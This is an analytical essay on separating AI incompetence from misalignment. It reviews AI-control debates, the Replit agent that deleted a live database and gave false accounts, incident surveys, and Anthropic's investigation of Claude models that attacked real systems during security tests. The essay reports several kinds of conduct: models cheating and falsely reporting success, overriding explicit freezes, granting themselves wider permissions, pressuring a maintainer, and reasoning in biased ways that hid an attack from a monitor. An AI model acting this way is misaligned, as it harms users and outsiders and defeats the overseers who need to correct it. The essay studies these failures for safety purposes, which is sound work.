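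The finding about length is more robust, though people disagree about what explains it. One commenter called it trivial because harder tasks cause more mistakes, which will make up a larger share of the total unless deliberate misbehaviour also increases. But more frequent random failures do not always raise the incoherence score. On a single pass-or-fail test they lower it, since the score equals the success rate. Over a whole set of tests the score could rise or fall, depending on how the failures are distributed.

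*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation that has little to do with the models. For many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning may justify only one or two of the options, while a long chain could justify more. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more, whichever model produced them. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question does not rule this out. Controlling the length of the reasoning directly could test it, but the study's reasoning budgets controlled length only loosely, and larger budgets mostly reduced incoherence.

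The researchers changed some of their wording in response. One of them wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name than "coherence", because the study did not measure whether a model contradicts itself within a single attempt. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post, calling parts of it sloppy, and the group revised it. The more modest name makes the result less striking but also harder to misread as a finding about whether AI systems have goals.

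### Careless work or hidden plotting

The measure was meant to help people decide which kind of failure to work on. A year earlier, in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), John Wentworth had argued that researchers were too worried about scheming. He criticised work on "AI control", which tries to make AI systems safe to use even if they deliberately try to subvert the safeguards. His main worry was what he calls "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong.

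In the scenario Wentworth thinks most likely, a company builds an AI of roughly human ability and asks it how to make a superintelligent successor safe. The AI gives a plausible but flawed answer. Nobody can test the answer without building the successor, so the company builds it, and the flaw proves fatal. In one variation, researchers examine the AI and correctly conclude that it is not scheming, but its plan still doesn't work. Wentworth considers 2% to 20% a sensible estimate of the chance that early AI schemes successfully, but he thinks most of the danger comes later.

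Buck Shlegeris, one of the main advocates of AI control, replied that these were fair limitations but a poor reason to give control less than about 20% of the total effort on safety. He thought it was clearly worthwhile to stop early AI systems from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale. He admitted he had not justified a numerical estimate in detail. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had identified their real disagreement but had not debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

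Another commenter tried putting invented numbers into Wentworth's story, with a 10% risk of disaster from early AI and a 99% risk from superintelligence. Humanity has to survive both stages, so its chance is

0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9%.

Removing the early risk would raise the chance of surviving both stages from 0.9% to 1%. Reducing the later risk by a single percentage point, to 98%, would double it to 1.8%. These figures favour Wentworth if the two improvements are equally hard to make. The commenter nevertheless concluded that both fields deserved billions of dollars, assuming that a given sum would improve the odds of surviving either stage by the same factor. If the later risk were only 20%, removing the early risk would matter much more. Neither side has good estimates of the quantities this calculation requires.

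*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, later made the case for worrying about careless work in more detail. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps show that the next is safe, and assumes that the AI doing the research is not scheming. The plan could still fail, because much of this research has no clear test of success and human judgement of it is unreliable in predictable ways. For example, someone has to decide what a model's honesty in an experiment implies about its honesty once it is more powerful.

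Training can make this worse. If people reward research that seems right to them, training removes the mistakes they can recognise and leaves the ones they can't. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human reviewer would look for. Bowkis and colleagues describe an agent that saves a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model being tested. Even if every study is correct within its stated uncertainty, several studies that rely on the same doubtful assumption provide much less reassurance than the same number of independent ones.

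There is already evidence of careless or misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes similar behaviour in everyday use. In his experience, AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks.

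These errors do not fit the "hot mess" picture well. If training leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers miss, those mistakes are systematic, and averaging the AI's answers over 32 attempts would not remove them. Wentworth and Shlegeris both worry mainly about systematic error, so a finding that most errors are scattered would not settle which of them is right. Neither would a low incoherence score, since a sincere misconception and a consistent deception can produce the same wrong answer every time.

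Shlegeris wants research on getting useful work out of AI systems whether or not they are scheming, but he recommends studying the two problems separately because they call for somewhat different techniques. If an AI is merely careless, reviewers can give it problems with known answers and learn something about where it goes wrong, but a schemer might do well on those problems. Wentworth warns that even without scheming, success on easily checked problems is a poor guide to an AI's other work, because an AI could make real breakthroughs in physics and still produce slop about the safety of its successors.

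On present evidence, careless work is the more common problem, and Wentworth is right that it could ruin a company even without any scheming. But it still isn't safe to ignore scheming, because the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine requires the first AI in the chain not to be scheming. If it is, its later assurances about its successors are worth very little.

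## Deleted databases: telling incompetence from a different aim

In July 2025 an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run online software businesses. The agent then gave false accounts of what had happened. Lemkin had only one incident and a set of chat messages to go on, whereas Hägele and his colleagues could ask a model the same question 30 times and check whether its errors were consistently in one direction. People who read Lemkin's messages disagreed about whether the agent was incompetent or dishonest.

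### What the agent did and what Replit fixed

Replit's agent writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary English, a practice called "vibe coding". Lemkin spent more than a week building an app with it, and at first he loved it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that by July 18 he was complaining that the agent covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports and lied about a unit test (an automatic check on one piece of a program).

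Then Lemkin found the database empty. The agent first told him that something must have cleared the data since he last logged in (Hackaday, 2025). When Lemkin asked whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze on code changes, it said that it had. It had run a command that wiped everything, although its standing instructions included the line "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". According to SaaStr, it had also received eleven warnings in capital letters not to change the code. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent said it "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the severity of its conduct at 95 out of 100. The lost records covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

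The agent also wrote that nobody could recover the data, because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reverses database changes. Four days after Lemkin announced the recovery, Hackaday reported as fact that Replit had no such feature.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion on July 20 and called it "unacceptable". He promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. Replit made or announced three main changes:

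- It separated the database that the agent uses for development from the live one. Until then a single database had served both purposes, which Lemkin had not realised.
- It improved the restore function and gave the agent access to Replit's own documentation. SaaStr says the agent had previously been unable to read the pages on backups and rollbacks.
- It began work on a planning mode, in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any.

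According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. The agent's changes to the structure of the development database still reach the live one when the user publishes the app, but Replit flags any that could remove data and waits for approval. SaaStr doubts that these measures can enforce a freeze. On July 20, Lemkin posted that there was no way to enforce one, and seconds later the agent broke the freeze again.

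### An unreliable tool or a liar?

Those who see the agent as an unreliable tool point out that a language model will produce an explanation on request, whether or not it has any record of the cause. Edzieba, a Tom's Hardware reader, argued that the agent had simply found a common excuse in its training text. Lemkin's question had also supplied most of the confession by mentioning the deletion, the lack of permission and the freeze. The agent's ability to quote its instructions afterwards does not show that it was taking them into account when it ran the command. Lemkin had made it write an apology email the day before he found the database empty. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, argues that forcing a model to admit its mistakes is a really bad idea.

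The false claim about the rollback also fits this reading. The agent did not have the relevant documentation, and its claim made the damage look worse than it was, whereas a system trying to hide what it had done would have had a strong reason to mention the rollback.

The case for calling the agent a liar is stronger if one ignores its confession and looks at what it did before and after. It broke an explicit instruction more than once. Its fake reports made unfinished work look finished, as one would expect if training had rewarded it for appearing to succeed. Under the functional definition of deception, the fake reports could count as deceptive, but the claim about the rollback could not, because the agent gained nothing from it.

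The deletion itself is harder to classify, because all the messages explaining it came after the command. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such misbehaviour. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that all AIs "lie" and that he should have challenged the agent's account, which is good advice whether the cause was incompetence or a different aim.

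Similar losses followed. In one case, found by March 2026 by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ran "terraform destroy", a command that dismantles an entire online system, and deleted two and a half years of students' submissions. An agent that runs a command with this name presumably knows that it destroys something, but may be wrong about what. According to Fortune (2026), users can make Claude Code ask permission before particular actions, but some let it decide more for itself to save time.

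### 698 incidents from social media

Shaffer Shane and his co-authors found that case by searching X for posts that mentioned an AI system alongside a word related to scheming or an expression of alarm. Each post also had to include an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, told to keep anything borderline, removed the clearly irrelevant posts. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the rest from 0 to 9.

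| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging duplicates | 698 |

To score 5, a post needed a transcript or screenshot of behaviour for which a scheming-related explanation was more plausible than an ordinary one. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, 30 scored 7 or more, and none scored 9.

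The researchers told Opus to assume an ordinary error whenever it was in doubt, because users sometimes present a plain mistake as a plot and early versions of the instructions had produced inflated scores. Caution was necessary because Opus passed only 895 of the 183,420 posts, so even a low error rate could account for many of them. If nearly all of the posts described ordinary errors or nothing relevant, wrongly passing 1% of those would have produced about 1,800 false reports, twice as many as Opus passed in total. An error rate of 0.25% would still account for about half of the 895.

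The researchers checked Opus against two human experts on 52 posts, far too few to detect an error rate that small. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.70 with each other and Opus scored 0.77 with their consensus. The cautious rule would probably also give a low score to a system that disguised its sabotage as a blunder.

The incident with the highest score, an 8, is a poor example of the *covert* pursuit of a goal, because the AI agent tried to pressure someone publicly. The agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a volunteer named Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". Its owner later released its instructions, which included nothing of the kind.

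Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals is "inherently blurred". They say that the worst harms they found, including the deleted databases, might be better explained by a failure to understand instructions or foresee consequences. This is hard to reconcile with their scoring rule, which was supposed to exclude incidents with an equally plausible ordinary explanation. The 698 incidents are therefore best treated as cases worth investigating. The researchers expect incompetence to become a less plausible explanation as models grow more capable.

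Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the five months, while the number of posts passing the first screening grew only 1.7-fold. The models may have become more inclined to misbehave, but people were also using more agents and perhaps posting better evidence.

### Looking for a plan in the reasoning

A post on X often shows only the end of an incident. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, and read the reasoning that the agents wrote out before acting. They define an "unintended behaviour" as an unsafe action that departs from what the user intended, although neither the instructions nor the surroundings were malicious. The agent's own reasoning must also show that it deliberately acted towards the harmful outcome. If an agent understands that the user wants to keep a file but clicks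 "Delete" instead of "Save", that is a mistake and doesn't count.

In the main example from Jones and colleagues, a user asks an agent to set up an account with limited access to a computer. The agent misreads the request and allows password logins for the whole machine, which makes it easier to break into. They do not count this as a mistake, because the agent planned the change and carried it out correctly.

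Shaffer Shane and colleagues would probably call the same misreading an ordinary error. The two approaches also differ on an incident in which a user asked Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to clear a cache of temporary files, and it deleted everything on a drive, including years of photographs. If its reasoning showed that it meant to empty one folder and typed the wrong location, Jones and colleagues would call this a mistake. If it had concluded that the user wanted the drive emptied, they would call it an unintended behaviour. Both versions could be mistakes under Google DeepMind's definition, which depends on whether the system knew that it would cause harm.

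Jones and colleagues separate out mistakes because they expect more capable models to make fewer of them. But more capable models may also get better at working out what someone meant by an ambiguous request. The researchers acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its action, and that the model could use that reasoning to deceive.

They also built a system that rewords harmless tasks until an agent does something unsafe. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, it succeeded on up to 72.5% of the starting points for operating-system tasks. This shows that innocent wording can cause serious harm, but ordinary users don't keep revising a request until it goes wrong, so the figure is weak evidence of how often they will encounter the problem.

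METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* applies a stricter standard. It collects 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR scores how far each agent *knowingly* went beyond its task and what it did to avoid detection, so the Replit deletion would qualify only if someone could show that the agent knew it was exceeding its permission.

Eighteen of the cases come from METR's tests of what models can do, and 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's safety reports on its models. Companies shared the other two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

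This is encouraging, but it covers only incidents that someone noticed. METR says it cannot rule out much worse ones that companies missed or kept to themselves. No one can calculate a rate from the 44 either, because METR chose the most interesting examples from more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating in its own tests.

### Anecdotes and mental words

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and others, 2025) argues that researchers studying AI scheming lack a clear theory of what they are looking for. It also argues that they are repeating the errors of 1970s attempts to teach apes human language, when researchers relied heavily on anecdotes and read human traits into the animals' behaviour. The Replit story fits this description well, as a striking anecdote whose best-known detail is that a computer program "panicked".

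Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept several criticisms of this kind. Experimenters may build scenarios that encourage bad behaviour, and a model that *can* deceive when someone sets up the right conditions may have little tendency to do so otherwise. They respond by collecting incidents from ordinary use, where nobody designed the situation to produce scheming. This answers the complaint about artificial experiments but not the one about anecdotes, because nobody can tell from 698 anecdotes how many sessions went well.

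*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* comes closer to an answer by counting sessions. It found that agents had seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of the nearly 5,000 sessions in one collection, SWE-chat, and had seriously oversold their work in 1.8%. In a second collection, from the research group Transluce, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. Such a large difference suggests that the rate depends heavily on who is using the agents and for what, so neither collection gives a figure for coding agents in general.

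The objection to mental vocabulary is easier to meet. A researcher can write that an agent reported a test as passed when the test had failed, instead of writing that the agent lied. Anyone with the logs can check that description, and the false report is still a serious problem. This description leaves out why the agent made the false report, but researchers can investigate that by changing the conditions and seeing whether the false report goes away.

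### "It could have done what you asked"

*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* argues the opposite, that people are too quick to blame failures on incompetence. In its example, a military drone shoots a child. The drone may be bad at aiming, or it may aim well but have learned to shoot anyone in a hat, because all the soldiers in its training data wore hats. A drone that can't aim hits people only by chance, but better aim would make a drone that targets hats more dangerous.

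The post argues that many coding failures resemble the drone that shoots people in hats. Claude Code can leave files alone, but its training rewarded it for making tests pass, which is not always what the user wants. The post explains invented facts similarly. Models learn to guess because a guess is sometimes right and earns a reward, while admitting ignorance earns nothing.

This helps explain the false claim about the rollback. The missing documentation explains why the agent was wrong, but not why it was so confident, since it could have written that it did not know. Giving it the documentation should therefore correct its answers about rollbacks but leave it just as likely to bluff about something else.

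However, showing that a system could have produced the right output proves very little. A pupil who writes that 7 × 8 is 54 was physically able to write 56. The post itself acknowledges that Claude Code may be sincerely trying to help without understanding that the user wants to keep certain files, which sounds like a lack of ability. One commenter asked why ordinary buggy code would not also count as misaligned, when the term was meant for a new kind of failure in which a machine behaves as if it were hostile.

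Better evidence would show that the system had recognised what the user wanted before doing something else. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe such a case, in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex was running in read-only mode. Codex noted this restriction in its reasoning before giving itself wider permissions and writing a file, whereas the Replit agent's confession came after the act.

### Three changes to try

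One practical way to classify a failure is to ask what would have prevented it. If a more capable model would have avoided it, the problem was reliability. If a clearer instruction would have been enough, the instruction was misspecified. If a capable model with clear instructions would still have done the same thing, the likely cause is what its training taught it to pursue. The answers below are judgements based on incomplete accounts, not on experiments.

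| Failure | More capable model | Clearer instruction | Different training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent wipes the database | Yes, if it had not foreseen what the command would do | Probably not, since the ban was explicit | Yes, if it had learned to put finishing a task above obeying |
| Replit's agent denies that a rollback is possible | Not without the documentation | Perhaps, if it told the agent to check first | Probably, if training rewarded admitting ignorance |
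| Antigravity empties the drive | Probably | Probably, if it named the folder | Unclear |
| An agent allows password logins for the whole machine | Perhaps | Probably | Perhaps |
| Codex writes a file in read-only mode | Probably not, since it had noticed the restriction | Probably not | Probably |

A deletion can have more than one cause, and the easiest fix may not address the most dangerous one. Naming the folder in the instruction would protect one user's photographs, but the next user might leave the name out.

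A company with a full record of the run could test some of these answers. It could restart the agent just before the harmful command, change only the instruction and see what happens, much as researchers later did with the break-ins of 2026. If the agent deleted the database in 1% of reruns with the original instruction, the company would need about 300 reruns with the new one, all without a deletion, to be reasonably confident that the wording had helped, by the rule of three. Testing the effect of capability is harder, since a newer model usually differs in its training as well as its skill.

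Replit could protect its customers' data without running any of these tests, because an agent that cannot write to the live database cannot wipe it directly, whatever its reason for trying. But separating the databases would not stop an agent from reporting a failed software test as passed. To fix that, Replit would have to know whether the agent had misread the result or had learned that reporting success earns approval.

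## The Claude break-ins of 2026: a diagnosis reversed in six weeks

An investigator can restart an agent just before its harmful act and change one thing only with the full record of the run and access to the model. Anthropic had both in the summer of 2026, when it discovered that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. On July 30 it mostly blamed the test setup. On September 9, after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, it withdrew that diagnosis and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and their actions reckless.

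### Four intrusions

The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice network to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". An outside company, Irregular, supplied the networks. Anthropic told each model that it had no internet access, but did not say which systems were off limits. A misconfiguration that neither company had noticed had left the internet connection open. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public products.

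Anthropic began looking for such incidents after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. It searched 141,006 test runs and within a day or so had found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the September report, adds a fourth, from a set of runs that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

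| Model | How its reasoning described its surroundings | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered one security company's database | Time ran out while it was preparing another package |
| An internal research model | A sealed replica of the internet | Attacked machines it took for other competitors' targets and got into one | It recognised a real company and stopped |
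| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company that was part of the exercise | Downloaded users' records and, in the most aggressive run, deleted an account | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines belonging to the exercise | Took control of an outside system and read one person's private information | It used up its allowance of text |

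Each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work, and everything the models did served the exercise. In at least two cases the exercise had become impossible. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the exercise did not work. It tried to give up seven more times.

### The July diagnosis

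*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) described the first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. The models had read that they had no internet access and had concluded, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they reached were simulated. Anthropic saw no sign that any of them had pursued a goal of its own. The newest model had stopped when it realised that its target was real, and this gave the company some hope that more advanced models would behave better.

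The July report already contained some of the evidence against this diagnosis. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern because it did not recognise the websites' identity certificates, which were genuine, and took the date, 2026, as proof that the whole environment was staged. Opus 4.7 kept going after it had recognised that the company was real.

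A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly reversed the diagnosis, blaming both operational security and two faults in the models: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September report renamed the first fault *biased reasoning*, meaning that a model reads evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing. Anthropic also regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

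The reversal depended partly on how misalignment is defined. Both reports found that the models had no goal beyond the exercise. In July the company treated this as a reason to doubt that alignment had failed. But a system can also be misaligned in how it pursues an assigned goal, if it harms people its developers would have wanted it to leave alone.

### Could Mythos 5 tell that the systems were real?

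A model that cannot tell a real server from a simulated one has made a mistake that better information or more skill would correct. To find out whether Mythos 5 could tell the difference, Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of the model each output it had received from the systems it contacted, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the run itself, Mythos 5 clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1%. It described the outputs as part of the simulation 72% of the time and otherwise did not address whether they were real.

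This shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but the gap between 79% and 1% exaggerates the bias. The copies were asked directly, while the original model had to raise the matter itself. The original had also read that it had no internet access, which gave it good reason to expect a simulation and to discount one or two realistic details.

How much to discount them is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a model starts out 99 to 1 confident that its surroundings are simulated, and that each output is twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. Under Bayes' rule, each independent piece of evidence doubles the odds that the surroundings are real:

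odds of real to simulated after *n* outputs = 2ⁿ : 99.

After one output, the odds that the surroundings are real are 2 to 99, and the model is right to keep thinking it is in a simulation. After seven, they are 128 to 99, so the surroundings are more likely real than not. After twenty, they are more than 10,000 to 1. A model that goes back to 99 to 1 in favor of a simulation before considering each new output will never change its mind, however many it sees.

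A perfect replica of the internet would explain all of the outputs at once, so the model could argue that they are not independent. But building such a replica for one exercise would be extraordinary, so the model should have considered the idea very unlikely from the start. Instead, Mythos 5 adopted the idea when it needed it to explain the evidence, writing that this was "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

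Anthropic's researchers also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Around the 70th of its 1,881 actions, shortly after it had settled on its plan, the model acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. That share fell to about 15% by the 250th action and was close to zero by the time the model published the package, even though the evidence that the systems were real had been growing throughout.

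Other answers are hard to accept as straightforward reports of what the model thought. When the researchers described a question as a private note that no operator would read, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%.

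### Changing the evidence and watching the action

A model's statements about its beliefs do not show whether those beliefs caused its actions. Anthropic investigated this by *resampling*, or rerunning the model many times from a chosen point in the record, often with edited evidence. If Mythos 5 attacked because it mistook real systems for simulated ones, evidence that they were real should have changed its actions as well as its statements.

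At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, the researchers added signs that the systems were real, such as genuine-looking certificate details. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the exercise stayed near 45%. In one rerun, it wrote that it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

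If both figures describe the same set of reruns, at least 33% of them must have acknowledged that the target might be real and acted anyway, because the figures add up to 133%.

In another condition, the researchers inserted a line stating that the machine was a live host on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 then never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it searched for a simulated way to do so. A system indifferent to harming outsiders would have had no reason to stop. The results fit a model that will not attack a target when it is certain the target is real, but will attack if any doubt remains. Alternatively, Mythos 5 may have stopped because the line looked like a message from the testers, since servers don't normally display messages saying they are not replicas.

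Reminders about the limits of the exercise had a similarly fragile effect. When the researchers inserted a message telling the model to leave alone any system its task did not name, what happened next depended on how recent the message was:

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The instruction was just as valid three turns later. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues along a path because it is already on it, and found the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. This is neither an innocent mistake about the facts nor a hidden plan. Archer and Suhendra similarly claim that language models extend a plot someone else began and cannot step back to question it. "Cannot" is too strong, since a fresh reminder made Mythos 5 step back nine times out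 of ten.

A separate incident makes it harder to attribute everything to the false statement about internet access. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled. The model took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026).

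Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied that incident for AISI using simulated copies of the test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. These faults were particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

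### The other models had different faults

Opus 4.7 had spent more than 1,800 actions failing to break into the practice system when it came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. When questioned during its attack on the company, it said the company was real 89% of the time. It said it had authorisation 75% of the time, because of the similar name and because the company was reachable from the exercise.

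Resampling, which had shown a gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did, confirmed that Opus 4.7's actions depended more on whether it believed it had permission than on whether the company was real. With the record unchanged, it acted against the company in about 69% of reruns. Adding a registration record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed the rate, at 67%. A banner forbidding access lowered it to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data and altered nothing. A firm note from the operator lowered the rate to zero.

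Opus 4.7 had made little effort to check that belief. In its reasoning, it questioned who owned the system, or whether it had permission, in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked who exactly had granted the authorisation, it admitted every time that it had none.

After its target shut down, the research model did investigate whether the internet it had reached was real. It spent about 50,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, on the question, but wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated. It counted 31% of the evidence as real, whereas a separate copy that saw the same items one at a time counted 66%. It reached the same wrong conclusion in 75% of reruns of this deliberation. Unlike Mythos 5, it readily admitted the bias when the researchers pointed it out.

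In July Anthropic had taken encouragement from this model's decision to stop. Resampling showed that the decision was partly luck. When the researchers reran the model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have needed about 120 actions to have an even chance:

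1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 0.49.

Anthropic notes that the decisions might not be independent, in which case a model that failed to stop at first could carry on indefinitely. Stopping did depend on the evidence, since the model never stopped when the researchers replaced the company with a fictitious one. When they began the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real, it stopped every time.

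### Honest mistake, negligence, recklessness or wilful blindness?

The early version of Opus 4.6 comes closest to an honest mistake. In its reasoning, it treated the machines as part of the exercise 87% of the time, and it kept trying to stop. But it briefly wondered whether it was attacking an unrelated party, and it never questioned whether it had permission. This looks like negligence on the Model Penal Code's scale of culpability.

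Anthropic calls Opus 4.7's conduct reckless, though negligence may fit better. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and the model hardly ever considered in its reasoning whether it had permission. But when the researchers asked what the system was, the model gave an average probability of 25% that it belonged to a real company unrelated to the exercise. If the model had a similar estimate before they asked, it accepted about a one-in-four chance of attacking an uninvolved company.

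The research model is harder to classify. It took care that a negligent person would omit, but it applied a stricter standard to evidence that would have ended its task. A person who did this would be negligent if they didn't notice and reckless if they did. The model's later admission of bias doesn't settle which description fits, because the model made it only after someone had suggested the answer.

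Mythos 5 is best described as reckless. It wrote down the risk, stated that the act would be wrong if the risk was real, and went ahead on weak grounds. Even its own estimate of 5% would be a substantial chance of attacking an outsider, and the only gain was success in an exercise. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

Wilful blindness would be a more serious charge, because the Code treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge unless the person actually believes otherwise. Mythos 5's stated probabilities were low, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware in its reasoning of misleading anyone. However, its low estimates seem to have followed from the action it was inclined to take next, which supports the charge. The exception still depends on what the accused actually believed, and that is the hardest thing to establish about a model.

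These grades do not match the damage done. In July the company judged that the four Opus 4.7 runs had done the most serious harm, because they reached a database of a real company's records. By September it was most concerned about Mythos 5, although it believes the 15 systems that installed the package all belonged to security companies looking for malware. Someone deciding on compensation would therefore start with Opus 4.7, even if Mythos 5 would be the greater worry when choosing which model to trust with another task.

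### What does it mean for a model to believe something?

Anthropic lists this among the questions it could not settle and reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about it. People usually assume that a person's private thoughts, honest answers and actions all reflect a single belief. In Mythos 5 they diverged. It wrote that its surroundings were simulated, admitted possible harm more often in "private", and acted the same way whether or not it thought those surroundings might be real.

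The researchers also used a tool that produces written descriptions of the model's internal activity. Of 234 actions in which Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, 44, or 19%, had a description indicating that the environment was real. This could be a sign of unspoken doubt, but the tool's descriptions are sometimes false, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

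The other methods have limits too:

- A model's written reasoning may leave out much of what influences it.
- Small changes in the wording of a question changed the answers.
- An edited record never perfectly matches the original test, and a rerun starts from a record that may already contain misconduct, which the model may simply continue.
- Language models did most of the scoring, and the researchers could not check all of it by hand.

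Because of the last problem, Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. That is a reason to trust the resampling results more than the 79% figure, which comes from a different kind of measurement than the 1% beside it. The researchers say they trust written reasoning and answers to questions most, because they have more experience interpreting them, but written reasoning had misled the company in July.

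For some purposes, such as choosing a safeguard, we don't need to settle what the models believed. We can say that Mythos 5 stops after an outright statement but not after strong hints, or that Opus 4.7 stops when there is a prohibition but not when given proof that the situation is real. Another team with access to the models could check these descriptions of their behaviour.

### Sealing the test or retraining the model

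If the failure was operational, the remedy is to fix the tests. In its August post, Anthropic asks outside testers to keep tests off the internet by default, check before every test that the environment is isolated, make sure the exercise can be solved, and run a monitor that ends the test if the model leaves its limits.

Anthropic now wants testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". In these incidents the claim was false, and it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as fake. The instruction would still have applied even with the connection open.

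In another set of reruns, the research model's instructions allowed it to end a broken exercise without penalty, and it did so every time within four turns of discovering that its target was down. This is good evidence that the setup contributed to the harm, and suggests that the model had no independent goal of attacking anyone.

Such measures would probably have prevented all four incidents, as Anthropic believes. But an agent doing ordinary work often needs the internet, so its users can't seal it off, and it may follow an instruction about scope less closely as the work goes on. If the models tend to explain away warnings, they will tend to do so in those settings too. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack.

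Biased reasoning can also defeat a monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors over the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic found no attempt by any of the models to hide evidence, but this reasoning would still have concealed the attack from an overseer, whatever the cause. Newer monitors, which block attempts to leave a test environment as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

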